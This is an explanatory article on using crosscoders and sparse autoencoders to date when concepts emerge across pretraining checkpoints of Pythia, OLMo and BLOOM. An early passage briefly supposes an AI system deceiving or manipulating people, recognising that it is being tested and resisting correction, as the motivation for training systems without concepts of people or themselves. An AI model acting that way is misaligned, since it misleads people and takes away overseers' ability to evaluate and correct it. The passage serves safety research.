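# Crosscoders across pretraining checkpoints: tracking when concepts emerge in language models

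## What it means for a concept to emerge inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its internal numbers are random when training begins. By the end, researchers can find patterns among them that respond to plural nouns, to the word "woman", or to the idea of a boss in several languages. Researchers who study concept emergence try to determine when such patterns form. One recent method, the crosscoder, uses a single shared set of patterns to describe many saved stages of a training run.

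Researchers want to know when a concept forms during training and whether it forms abruptly or gradually. A harder question is whether a model trained only on a narrow selection of text, such as mathematics and code, would still form concepts of people or of itself.

Some AI safety researchers would like capable systems that lack concepts of people and of themselves. They reason that a system needs a model of people to deceive or manipulate them, and a model of itself and its situation to recognise a test or resist correction. The plan works only if leaving the relevant text out of the training data prevents the system from learning these concepts. Crosscoder studies of pretraining have dealt mostly with grammar and general text patterns, so most of the evidence on this point comes from other methods.

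### Pretraining and its checkpoints

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where a good model assigns a high probability to "sugar". The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A training step is one update of the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of text.

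Because the loss averages over many kinds of prediction, it is a poor guide to what the model is learning at any moment. Trott describes a study by Tyler Chang and co-authors of models with about 124 million weights. The models' predictions came closest first to word frequencies, then to the statistics of word pairs, and then to those of three-, four- and five-word sequences. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues for studying training as well as finished models. It cites a related finding that a smooth overall loss curve can hide abrupt gains in single skills, which become visible only when researchers split the loss by type of example.

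To look inside a model partway through training, researchers need a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights saved at that point. Few developers publish checkpoints, and most of the research relies on a handful of open model families.

The most heavily used suite is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this purpose. It has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints each. One checkpoint is the untrained model at step 0, ten fall at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and the other 143 come every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. All sizes processed the same text, mostly English, in the same order. The team also released tools that reconstruct every batch, so a researcher who sees a change between two checkpoints can look up the text the model processed in between.

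OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), offers longer runs. The first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and again the data order. For the later OLMo 2 1B, Ai2 retrained the first 37,000 steps to save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. According to the model card, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, this rerun differs slightly from the original because large training runs are not exactly repeatable, even from the same starting weights. The newer OLMo 3 also has public checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses a series of them from the first training stage, from step 0 to step 1,413,814.

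BLOOM is useful because it covers 46 natural and 13 programming languages, but it has few valid checkpoints. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) counts six, eight and four for the three smallest models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that 10 of 40 BLOOM checkpoints were byte-identical to another one. For the 560-million-weight model, the files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 are the same, and there is no way to tell from them which label is right. All eight checkpoints of BLOOM-1b1, which has 1.1 billion weights, are usable.

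### Converting steps to tokens

Studies date events in different units, so their results need converting to a common unit before comparison. The number of tokens a model has processed is the number of training steps multiplied by the number of tokens per batch. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so 143,000 steps amount to about 300 billion tokens.

Batch sizes differ between model families. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists step 738,000 of the first OLMo 1B at 3,094 billion tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens per step, twice as many as Pythia. BLOOM-1b1 used batches of 256 sequences, a quarter as many as Pythia.

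| Model | Tokens per step | At step 1,000 | At step 10,000 | Whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion | 21 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B (first release) | 4.2 million | 4.2 billion | 42 billion | 3.1 trillion |
| OLMo 2 1B (early rerun) | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion | 21 billion | 78 billion |
| BLOOM-1b1 | 0.5 million | 0.5 billion | 5 billion | 341 billion |

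The two main crosscoder studies of pretraining both use Pythia but measure training progress in different units. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses steps. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses tokens, and its Pythia labels appear to assume a round 2.0 million tokens per step. On that assumption, its "1B" checkpoint is step 512, "4B" is step 2,000, and "286B" is the final step, where the true count is about 300 billion tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses percentages of the training run and places one reorganisation of Pythia at 0.4 to 1.1%, or roughly steps 500 to 1,600 (1 to 3.4 billion tokens).

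### Why researchers look for directions and not neurons

A language model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, called its activations. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the current list to compute a result, then adds that result to the list. The list after layer ℓ is therefore the starting list plus the results of layers 1 through ℓ. This running sum is called the residual stream. In Pythia-1B, it has 2,048 numbers per token and passes through 16 layers.

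*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. Some neurons, the individual units whose outputs make up a list of activations, come close to representing a single concept. A neuron that represented only "blue" would take a high value at the word "blue" and stay near zero elsewhere, and changing its value would push the output towards or away from blue things. Many other neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret.

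A common explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions there typically have a cosine of about 0.02, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. If each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are active on any one token, the concepts interfere little with one another. Each neuron then takes part in many concepts. Multiplying the activations by a concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products (the dot product) measures how strongly that concept is present.

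Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and researchers have found some information stored in curved or other nonlinear forms that no single direction captures. Direction-based methods could therefore date a concept's emergence too late, because the concept could have existed in the model for some time in a form they miss.

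### Sparse autoencoders

Even if concepts are directions, nobody hands the researcher a list of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns such a list from the activations of one model at one layer. Writing x for the activations on a token, it computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E turns x into a much longer list f of feature activations, and the function ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder matrix D then rebuilds the original activations as a weighted sum of its columns, one column per feature (b and c are constants that the network also learns). Each column is the direction of its feature. Training minimises

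‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖Dᵢ‖

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and the second charges a price for every active feature, in proportion to its activation fᵢ and the length ‖Dᵢ‖ of its column. The number λ sets how heavy that price is. Under this pressure the SAE tends to explain each token with few features out of many thousands, and features of this kind are often far easier to interpret than neurons.

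The training uses no labels, so researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages on which it is most active. Bayazit and colleagues did this for Pythia-1B, using a crosscoder with 16,384 features of the same kind that an SAE produces. One feature is active on the singular noun "woman", and another on plural nouns for human beings, such as "people", "students" and "bloggers". These descriptions are human judgements about a sample of text, and the team reports that many features from early checkpoints had no clear description.

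### Probes and the readout

With a linear probe, the researcher instead chooses the concept first. To test for grammatical number, the researcher collects sentences with singular and plural subjects, records the model's hidden states (its activations at a given layer) and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. High accuracy on unseen sentences shows that the hidden states carry the information, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also succeed without the model having learned the concept, so He and colleagues compare their probes with one on the untrained model and another that receives only the prompt's tokens. The token-only probe would do equally well if surface cues were enough.

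The readout, or unembedding matrix, is the model's last stage. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the final hidden state, and a higher score means a higher predicted probability. The readout starts out random and changes during training, which matters for any study that uses the model's answers to date when a concept emerges.

### Three senses of having a concept

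Saying that a model "has" the concept of a plural subject at some checkpoint can mean different things, which do not always occur together in practice. A probe may be able to decode from the model's hidden states whether the subject is plural. A sparse dictionary may contain a feature that is active on plural subjects and on little else. Or the model may use the concept, so that its output changes in the right way when the subject changes between singular and plural.

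He et al. show that a model can contain information before its outputs reflect it. They gave Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet", which call for "are". At step 1,000 the model scored the incorrect "is" higher, but when they applied the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher. Something in the hidden state already favoured the plural verb, but the step-1,000 readout did not turn it into the correct answer. A study based only on the model's answers would have dated the emergence too late.

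A feature can also be present without mattering to a given task. Bayazit and colleagues measure this with the indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct word over the wrong one would fall if they set the feature to zero. They estimate it from gradients because zeroing each feature separately would take too long. A feature with an indirect effect near zero may still describe the text accurately, but it has little influence on that choice of word.

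Correct output does not prove that a model has a single dedicated feature. The model may get the right answer from a frequent word pair alone, or it may have several ways to reach it. Trott and a colleague studied how Pythia models separate the senses of ambiguous words, such as the animal and the meat in "friendly lamb" and "marinated lamb". The ability appeared fairly sharply near step 1,000. When they disabled the attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between words) that seemed responsible, performance dropped but did not vanish, especially in the larger models, where other heads served a similar function.

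If a dictionary has no feature for a concept, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. A dictionary has a fixed number of features, and training uses them for whatever most improves the reconstruction, so a rare concept may get none even though a probe can find it easily. This is a serious limitation for the question about restricted training data, because a dictionary with no feature for people would not show that the model has no concept of them.

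In the crosscoder studies, a feature emerges when it goes from nearly absent to lastingly present, under a stated measure and threshold. How abrupt this change looks depends partly on how far apart the checkpoints are. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so a feature that seems to appear all at once between them may have taken up to 2.1 billion tokens to form.

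## How a crosscoder compares checkpoints

Two SAEs learn partly different features even when they are trained on the same model. This makes it hard to follow a feature through training by the simplest method, which is to train an SAE on each checkpoint and look for the same feature in every one.

### Separate SAEs learn different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same part of Pythia-160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. An SAE's features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching between two lists. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity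 of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of features met this threshold. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Training more SAEs increased the share of matched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no partner in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in a second SAE was active on small groups of characters inside longer words.

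Larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match under a different seed when the SAEs had 512 features, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also studied transcoders, which are related dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. Only about 22,000 features recurred across seeds in a million-feature transcoder trained on Google's Gemma 3 4B. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that stability also depends on sparsity. SAEs with 64 or 128 active features per token became more stable with longer training, while those with 256 stayed near zero stability throughout. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a prediction based on statistics from a single SAE ranked the stable one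 higher 87% of the time.

The disagreement is less serious than it looks from these numbers, at least for common features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Features that almost never recurred contributed little to the reconstruction. As a group, they also occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so the SAEs seem to have divided the same region along different axes. But the unstable features were also rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the disagreement is more likely to affect a study of a rare concept than a study of plural nouns.

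Comparing checkpoints adds a second source of difference, because the model itself has changed. If a feature in the SAE for step 4,000 has no match in the SAE for step 2,000, the model may have learned the concept in between, it may have moved the concept to a new direction, or the two SAEs may have divided the same region differently. Using one seed for every SAE might make the last of these less likely. Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 depended on a shared seed. However, a shared seed would not help with a concept that changed direction.

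### One dictionary for all checkpoints

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) removed the matching step by fitting one dictionary to several sets of activations at once. They used this method on the layers of a single model and on related models, and Ge and colleagues later used it on training checkpoints.

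The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint and records the activations at one layer. Writing xₜ for the activations of checkpoint t on a given token, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜxₜ + b)

x̂ₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

The crosscoder uses the SAE's equations with a subscript t added to mark the checkpoint. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix Eₜ, and the crosscoder sums the encoder outputs of all checkpoints before applying ReLU. This gives one list of feature activations f per token, shared by all checkpoints. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder matrix Dₜ, which reconstructs that checkpoint's activations from the shared list. Because the list is shared, feature 500 is the same feature at every checkpoint, and features don't need to be matched across checkpoints afterwards.

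*Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* describes a two-model crosscoder more simply, as an SAE trained on both models' activations joined end to end. For 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, which has 768 activations per token at each layer, the joined list would have 24,576 entries.

Training minimises

Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₜ ‖Dₜᵢ‖

where Dₜᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i at checkpoint t. The first term adds up the reconstruction errors at all checkpoints. Ge and colleagues first scale every checkpoint's activations to the same average length, so that no checkpoint dominates this sum. The scaling has a side effect in models whose early activations consist largely of position signals. In a GPT-2 model of this kind, other features had misleadingly small decoder vectors at the first checkpoints.

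The second term, the sparsity penalty, multiplies each feature's activation by its decoder norms (the lengths of its decoder vectors) because the activation alone has no fixed scale. Dividing a feature's activations by ten and multiplying its decoder vectors by ten leaves every reconstruction unchanged. If the penalty counted only activations, training could reduce the penalty this way without making the dictionary any sparser.

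### Why the penalty adds up the norms

An ordinary SAE trained on the combined list would treat a feature's decoder vectors as one long vector and penalize its total length, √(Σₜ ‖Dₜᵢ‖²). Lindsey and colleagues instead penalize the sum of the separate lengths, Σₜ ‖Dₜᵢ‖. The difference is largest for small norms. If a feature has norm 1 at one checkpoint, adding a norm of 0.1 at a second raises the sum from 1 to 1.1, but raises the total length only from 1 to 1.005. The sum therefore penalizes the small added norm twenty times as much, so training tends to remove it if the feature explains very little at that checkpoint.

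This pressure towards zero lets researchers read a small norm as a sign that the feature is absent. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that the sum produces features specific to one model, while the total length does not. The sum also makes a crosscoder's loss comparable with the combined loss of separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues note that the total-length version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, so it may suit studies that do not look for differences between sources. Studies of emergence do look for those differences, which favours the sum, but the sum also introduces distortions that matter when researchers date features.

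### What makes it the same feature

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same at two checkpoints if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and co-authors, who fitted one dictionary to all layers of a model, which required each feature to keep the same direction in every layer. When Lindsey and colleagues compared layers, most features kept their direction better than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even where their norms stayed high. A method that required a fixed direction would have split many of these features into several.

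The loss favours having feature 500 represent one concept at every checkpoint, although the equations don't require it. If the feature stood for plural nouns at step 2,000 and for prices at step 8,000, every plural noun would also add the price direction to the reconstruction at step 8,000, because the checkpoints share the feature's activations. The error would then rise. Ge and colleagues make this argument and add that using two features for one concept wastes room in the dictionary.

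The encoder computes a feature's shared activation by adding up signals from every checkpoint, so the activation on a token may come almost entirely from the late ones. At an early checkpoint, the feature's decoder vector then captures whatever the early activations have in common on those tokens. That vector might represent a forerunner of the concept or something simpler that occurs alongside it. *fmxcoders*, a study of crosscoders fitted across the layers of one model, found that decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, although only one or two layers drove each feature's activation.

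Ge and colleagues tested whether decoder norms can be compared fairly across checkpoints. For each feature in a small crosscoder on Pythia-160M, they trained a separate linear probe on each checkpoint to predict when the feature would be active, so no probe had access to later checkpoints. Probe error was lower at checkpoints where the feature's decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across features. Decoder norm therefore tracks how easily the information can be decoded from a checkpoint, though more closely for some features than for others.

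### Reading a feature's history

Each feature has one decoder vector per checkpoint, and its history lies in how their lengths and directions change.

| Event | Decoder norm | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Near zero, then lastingly high | Has little meaning before the rise |
| Death | High, then near zero | Has little meaning after the fall |
| Rotation | High before and after | Low cosine between earlier and later vectors |
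| Split | One feature falls while one or more others rise | New vectors lie close to the old one |

The cosine comparison makes sense because the checkpoints come from one training run and share a coordinate system that changes gradually. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so even a moderate value indicates continuity between checkpoints. Ge and colleagues initialize every checkpoint's decoder with the same values, so any rotation between them arose as the crosscoder learned to fit the activations.

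Splits are the hardest to interpret. A broad concept may divide into narrower ones, for example when a feature for plural nouns gives way to one for plural subjects and one for plural objects. In temporal splitting, the crosscoder represents one lasting concept as several features, each active in a different stretch of training. Ge and colleagues found three features that were all active on long passages of repeated text, each during a separate period. Viewed alone, each would seem to appear and disappear abruptly. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to read the passages on which the features are active and search the dictionary for features with similar directions.

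With only two checkpoints, one number summarises the norms. Bayazit and colleagues write the relative decoder norm as

‖D₂ᵢ‖ / (‖D₁ᵢ‖ + ‖D₂ᵢ‖)

A value near 0 means the feature is present mainly at the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it is present mainly at the second, and a value near 0.5 means it is about equally strong at both. Rescaling a feature's activations does not affect the ratio. The cutoffs for calling a feature shared or exclusive are conventions. In the open source replication, features between 0.3 and 0.7 counted as shared, which allows one norm to be up to 2.3 times the other. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues called a feature exclusive to one model if its value was below 0.05 or above 0.95, where one norm is at least 19 times the other.

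An invented feature shows how much the choice of checkpoints matters. Its decoder norms are:

| Step | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Comparing steps 1,000 and 8,000 gives 1.00/1.05, or 0.952, so the feature counts as exclusive to the later checkpoint. Comparing steps 1,000 and 4,000 gives 0.90/0.95, or 0.947, which is just below the cutoff. Comparing steps 4,000 and 8,000 gives 0.53, so the feature counts as shared.

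The ratio measures only a feature's presence. Bayazit and colleagues also built a causal version, the relative indirect effect (RelIE), which replaces the norms with the feature's effects on a task.

### A gate for each checkpoint

The basic crosscoder uses ReLU, which lets through every positive activation, however small. Ge and colleagues found that many of the small activations were noise. They replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that the crosscoder learns for each feature.

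A threshold on the shared activation alone would cause trouble. As He and colleagues explain, a feature would then be active on a token at every checkpoint or at none, including checkpoints from before the concept existed. Ge and colleagues therefore include the decoder norm in the test. Writing zᵢ for the summed encoder output before any threshold, the activation of feature i at checkpoint t is

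fₜᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ‖Dₜᵢ‖ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The product zᵢ‖Dₜᵢ‖ is the length of the vector the feature would add to the reconstruction at that checkpoint. If the invented feature has a threshold θ of 0.5 and a token gives it a z of 2, the products at the five checkpoints are 0.04, 0.10, 0.80, 1.80 and 2.00, so the feature is off at steps 512 and 1,000 and on from step 2,000. A threshold on z alone would turn it on at all five. Rescaling the activations and decoder vectors as described earlier doesn't change the product, so the arbitrary scale doesn't affect the gate.

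A very strong input can still activate a weak feature. For example, a token with a z of 12 would contribute 0.60 at step 1,000 and pass the threshold. Ge and colleagues wanted this because it keeps a feature from becoming permanently inactive at some checkpoints. But it also means that features absent at a checkpoint keep small positive norms there instead of falling to exactly zero. Researchers therefore need a cutoff for presence, and the number of features they count as present depends on where they set it.

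The height of a norm curve means little on its own, because the rescaling can multiply all of a feature's norms by the same factor. Only the curve's shape is informative, so both teams divide each curve by its maximum before plotting it.

### The tanh penalty

Ge and colleagues also changed the sparsity penalty. The original penalty grows in proportion to a feature's contribution, so it shrinks even strong, useful activations. Their version applies the function tanh to each contribution, which is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1. When a contribution grows from 2 to 4, the original penalty doubles, but the tanh penalty rises only from 0.96 to just under 1.00. For small contributions the two penalties are nearly equal, so the tanh version still discourages weak activations.

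Averaged over a batch of tokens, the tanh values give ωₜᵢ, a soft count of how often feature i is active at checkpoint t. The full penalty is

λ Σₜ Σᵢ ωₜᵢ (1 + ωₜᵢ/ω₀)

The factor in brackets increases the penalty on each use of a feature that is active often, and the constant ω₀ sets the frequency at which this increase begins to matter. He and colleagues, who use a version of this penalty in their own crosscoder, set ω₀ to 0.01. The penalty per use is then twice the basic amount for a feature with a frequency of 1%, and eleven times that amount for one with a frequency of 10%. This discourages features that are active almost everywhere and hard to describe.

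### How abrupt is abrupt?

The rise width is the training time a feature takes to go from 10% to 90% of its peak decoder norm. The invented feature's norm peaks at 1.00, so the rise is measured from 0.10 to 0.90. The norm passes 0.10 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and reaches 0.90 by step 4,000. If it rises steadily between checkpoints, the rise width is at most 3,000 steps, or 6.3 billion tokens in Pythia.

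Steps 1,000 to 4,000 make up about 2% of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, so the curve would look almost vertical there on a linear step axis. Many training plots use a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the step count takes up the same space. The count doubles twice between steps 1,000 and 4,000, so the same curve becomes a gentle slope.

The effect reverses late in training. The later checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used are roughly 14,000 steps apart. A feature that is absent at step 89,000 and at full strength at step 102,000 has a rise width of up to 13,000 steps, more than four times that of the invented feature. On a logarithmic axis, the same rise spans only a fifth of a doubling and looks almost instantaneous. Anyone claiming that a concept emerged abruptly therefore needs to give both the unit of measurement and the spacing of the checkpoints around the rise.

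Checkpoint spacing also limits what a study can measure. If Bayazit and colleagues had followed the invented feature with their crosscoder for steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000, they would have known that it was partly formed by step 2,000, but not when it stopped rising, which could have been almost at the end of training. A three-checkpoint crosscoder can place a feature in a broad stage of training but cannot show whether it formed abruptly.

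Even the peak depends on how long the study continues. If the invented feature later reached a norm of 2.00 at step 100,000, the 90% mark would move from 0.90 to 1.80. The feature would then be less than halfway to its peak at step 4,000, and its rise would count as slow.

### The cost of more checkpoints

Closer spacing requires more checkpoints, and each one needs its own encoder and decoder. Ge and colleagues' largest dictionary has 98,304 features for the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M. Each encoder or decoder matrix has 98,304 × 768 weights, or about 75 million, so the two matrices for one checkpoint have about 151 million. A crosscoder for one layer across 32 checkpoints therefore has about 4.8 billion weights, while the whole model has 160 million.

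At four bytes each, these weights take up 19 gigabytes. Ge and colleagues trained with the Adam optimiser, which stores two more numbers per weight and brings the total to 58 gigabytes. They used 800 million tokens, which at 768 activations per token for each of 32 checkpoints comes to about 20 trillion activations. To handle this much memory and data, they divided the checkpoints among several processors. Each processor encodes and decodes only its own checkpoints, and the processors combine their encoder outputs to form the shared activations.

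Training a crosscoder takes about as much computing time as training a set of separate SAEs, each with as many features as the crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues found that when training used a lot of computation, separate SAEs needed about half as much as a crosscoder to reach the same loss, although they tested crosscoders across layers, not checkpoints. Ge and colleagues trained an SAE on each Pythia checkpoint with identical settings. Their crosscoder came close to these SAEs in both accuracy and sparsity, and did slightly better on the final checkpoint.

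Covering all 154 of Pythia's checkpoints with the same dictionary would take 23 billion weights. Larger models need more weights per feature, because each feature's vectors grow with the width of the model. Ge and colleagues used a third as many features for Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and their crosscoder still needed 8.6 billion weights. Bayazit and colleagues used 16,384 features and three checkpoints of Pythia-1B, which required only about 200 million weights.

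## Following features through 32 checkpoints of Pythia

Ge and colleagues (ICLR 2026) say they were the first to fit crosscoders to checkpoints from a training run. They recorded activations from a middle layer of Pythia-160M (layer 6 of 12) and Pythia-6.9B (layer 16 of 32) at 32 checkpoints, 20 of which come from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps. They trained the crosscoders on 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, a general text dataset different from the one used to train Pythia.

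For Pythia-160M, the smaller model, the team trained dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 features. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately with fewer active features. The largest had 128 features for each dimension of the activations. The dictionary for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768 features, or 8 per dimension, so it probably misses more of what its model represents.

Ge and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features from each model, and most of the curves followed one of two patterns. Initialization features are present at step 0, before any training, while the norms of emergent features start near zero and rise later.

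### Features that exist before training

A model with random weights already has interpretable features, probably because each token in the vocabulary starts with its own random vector, which stays the same wherever the token occurs. The residual stream carries this vector up through the layers, so a dictionary can find a direction that marks the token. For example, one initialization feature is active on "vocal", including inside the word "vocalist". In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features were of this kind.

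Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied such features more closely in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote a description and used it to predict where in a text the feature was active. In Pythia-6.9B, these predictions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained model. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, accuracy fell almost to chance, which supports the explanation above. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and co-authors had also found a clear difference in an earlier study of one-layer models.

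Features in the random models tended to be active on one token or a handful at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of the trained models were active on a wider range of tokens. A feature for the token "people" at step 0 would therefore not be evidence that the untrained model had a concept of people.

In Ge and colleagues' plots, the initialization features drop suddenly near step 128 (about 270 million tokens), recover, and then decay gradually. The team does not explain the dip.

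### The turn near step 1,000

Most emergent features begin to rise around step 1,000, when Pythia had processed 2.1 billion tokens. They peak at very different times, and some appear only late in training. The starting point is approximate because the checkpoints on either side are steps 512 and 2,000. It is also close to step 1,430, when, as He and colleagues note, Pythia's warmup ended. During warmup, the learning rate (which scales each weight update) rises to its maximum, so the training schedule might have influenced when the features began to rise.

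Ge and colleagues also compared the directions of emergent features at different checkpoints. The directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to those after it. They then rotated more slowly, and at the final checkpoint they were still noticeably similar to the directions just after step 1,000.

The sharp turn, which the team calls a universal turning point, is less informative than that name suggests, because these features barely exist before step 1,000 and their decoder directions mean little then. The slow rotation afterwards is better evidence, because by then the features have substantial norms.

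In an independent study, *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M instead of using a crosscoder. They matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by the tokens that activated them. By their count, features appeared, disappeared and changed roles about 40 times as fast, per step, in the first 1,000 steps as afterwards.

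Some of that difference is probably an artefact. Separate SAEs always leave some features unmatched, and the later intervals between checkpoints are 9 to 40 times as long as the first. The same number of unmatched features would therefore give a much lower rate per step later on, even if the model changed no faster at the start.

Stecher and colleagues' results for long-lived features do not depend on such rates. In Pythia-160M, they could follow 51 features through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Of these, 37 were present by step 1,000. About a third of the 51 were weakly active even at step 0, so some of the lasting structure grew out of patterns in the random starting weights. In Pythia-410M, 29 of 49 long-lived features were present by step 1,000.

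At step 1,000, the long-lived features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. This is consistent with a large change of direction early in training. It agrees with the crosscoder result only if that change was not yet complete at step 1,000, and the next checkpoint in the SAE study, step 10,000, is too late to settle that.

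### Gradual and abrupt rises

The smooth loss curve might hide many small, sudden changes in individual features. Ge and colleagues tested this by measuring how long each emergent feature took to go from first appearance to peak. The times varied considerably, with some features forming abruptly and others gradually.

The team presents this as a qualitative finding and does not report what share of features was abrupt. Its measure, time to peak, also differs from the rise width. A feature that reaches 90% of its peak by step 4,000 and then rises slowly until the end of training has a short rise width but a very long time to peak. Some of the abrupt cases may also be fragments of a longer-lasting concept, since the team found temporal splitting in its dictionaries. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that all features switch on suddenly.

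Most emergent features lasted once they had formed. Ge and colleagues defined a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm was above 0.3, and most features had lifetimes of more than 60% of the checkpoints. This percentage depends heavily on how the checkpoints are spaced. About a third of them come before step 1,000, so a feature that passes the threshold at step 1,000 and stays above it has a lifetime of only about two thirds of the checkpoints. A feature that first passes it at step 14,000 has a lifetime of at most 12 of the 32 checkpoints, or 38%, even if it lasts for the remaining 90% of training.

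A lifetime above 60% thus means that a feature formed within the first few thousand steps and stayed. Features with shorter lifetimes include some that disappeared and some that formed late, and measuring how often Pythia loses a learned concept would require separating the two groups.

### Simple features tend to come first

To see whether complex concepts take longer to form, the team had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 to 5, based on the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly. A feature for one specific word scored 1, a feature for a phrase or type of sentence scored about 3, and a feature that united varied contexts under an interesting theme scored 5.

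Features with higher complexity scores tended to peak later (r = 0.309, p = 0.002). The association is unlikely to be chance, but it is too weak for a single concept's complexity to predict when that concept will form. Peak time accounts for less than 10% of the variation in complexity (r² = 0.095), and with 100 features, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. The scores are also one model's judgements, and the dates show when features peaked, not when they first appeared.

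A second test used fixed rules to pick out three known types of feature in the Pythia-6.9B dictionary.

| Type | Where it is active | Features found | When they mostly appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | On whatever follows a particular token | 230 | Steps 1,000 to 5,000 (2 to 10 billion tokens) |
| Induction | On a token that occurred earlier, where the model can predict the same continuation | 827 | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens) |
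| Context-sensitive | On many tokens in passages of one kind | 822 | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens) |

A previous-token feature might be active on any token that comes after "Dr". A feature counted as one if the same token came before more than 80% of the tokens it was active on, and no single token made up 30% or more of those it was active on. An induction feature helps the model reuse earlier text. If "Emmett Till" has already appeared in an article, such a feature is active on the next "Emmett" and raises the score of "Till" as the next token. The rule for induction features excluded those that were also active on the first "Emmett", since they might only mark a common word pair.

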